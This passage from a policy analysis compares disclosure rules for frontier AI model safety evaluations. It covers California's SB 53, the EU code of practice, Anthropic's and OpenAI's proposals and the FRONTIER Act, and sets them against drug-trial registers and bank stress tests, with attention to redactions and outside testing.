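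In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies called for mandatory evaluations that are "substantive, transparent, and independent". They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models could do. The letter didn't specify which results should be public or when.

### State laws and the European code

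California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is already in force and is evidently the model for much of the FRONTIER Act. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, though unlike the July bill, the law doesn't require them to send it to a regulator.

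Legislators found outside testing the hardest part to agree on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how California added a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 that developers use an outside evaluator, then removed it. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. New York also dropped the requirement from its RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it in SB 315, and a Michigan bill that includes it was not close to passing in June 2026.

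California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which outsiders were involved in testing, but not to name them or give their findings. Readers of a system card should therefore be able to learn that outsiders took part. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1, which refers to an unnamed "partner", shows how little such a disclosure can reveal.

In the European Union, the regulator receives more information than the public does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, generally without redactions. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The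 code calls for a public summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards.

This gives the regulator more information than California's law does but may give the public less. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, but the Act requires it to protect confidential business information and doesn't require it to publish the evaluation. Europe's rules therefore share the main gap in the July bill.

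### Marking every redaction

At least one AI company supports the idea that companies should flag what they remove. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have large developers publish a system card summarizing their tests and results when they release a model. They could remove trade secrets, confidential business information and dangerous details, provided that every omission was "briefly identified and justified in the public version". The framework would exempt start-ups and give companies 30 days to correct a violation.

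When results are left out, it is much better to tell readers that they are missing. In the antidepressant example, a doctor who knew that 23 trials were missing would have read the other 51 more skeptically. In 2024, the UK institute disclosed a gap in its biology findings but didn't justify it.

However, marking a removal can reveal the result if a company publishes its biology scores when they are low and writes "removed for public safety" when they are high. The company can prevent this by deciding in advance which kinds of finding to keep private and withholding them whatever the result.

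Someone also needs to check the justifications. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would make testing by the US center compulsory before release, but wouldn't let the center block a model. It also asked companies to publish transparency reports with "appropriate redactions". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that the company would write both the framework and the report and choose what to leave out, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". An annual audit wouldn't help, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan wanted a fixed list of what reports must contain, a full copy filed with a regulator, and someone to settle disputes over redactions.

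The FRONTIER Act, which came out a month later, in July, partly meets that objection. A regulator would hold the full text, but the formal review of disputed redactions would cover only the assessors' reports, not the release-day reports, where most results on individual models would appear. The Attorney General could still sue over an unjustified redaction in a release-day report, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, but a lawsuit is a slow and disproportionate way to resolve a dispute over a short passage.

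### Four points of comparison

| Rule | Is the test itself announced? | Who decides on redactions? | Delay allowed | Who sees the unredacted result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug-trial law | Yes, near the start | Results follow a set form | One year, or up to three before approval | The FDA, if the sponsor seeks approval |
| US bank stress tests | Yes, in advance | Federal Reserve | Until the announced date | Federal Reserve |
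| FRONTIER Act (July), developer's report | At release | Developer, with reasons | Until release, or longer for a confidential release | Under Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (July), assessor's report | On publication | Developer, with reasons and possible review | 30 days, plus any dispute | Under Secretary, and the Attorney General on request |
| California SB 53 | At release | Developer, with reasons | Until release | Nobody outside the company automatically |
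| EU code of practice | In the public summary, if there is one | Developer | Up to 15 business days for the regulator's copy | AI Office |
| Anthropic's proposal | At release | Developer, with reasons | Until release | Not specified |

The AI rules require publication sooner than the drug law does, and most require some results on the day the model is released. They are weakest on announcing tests before the results are known. The drug register works because each trial is entered before it has results, but under the AI rules the public first learns of a test from a document the developer writes after seeing the results. Developers also make the first decision on redactions under all five AI rules in the table, whereas the Federal Reserve decides what to publish about banks.

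Neither SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER Act would have required disclosure of the UK institute's missing biology findings on Sonnet. Under SB 53, Anthropic would have had to summarize its own biology assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part. The FRONTIER Act would also have given the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report, but that report could have left out the institute's findings. A register like the one for drug trials would have listed the biology test as a separate entry, with a deadline for the institute's result. It could still have asked for more time on security grounds, but the overdue entry would have stayed on a public website until the institute published something or gave a reason.
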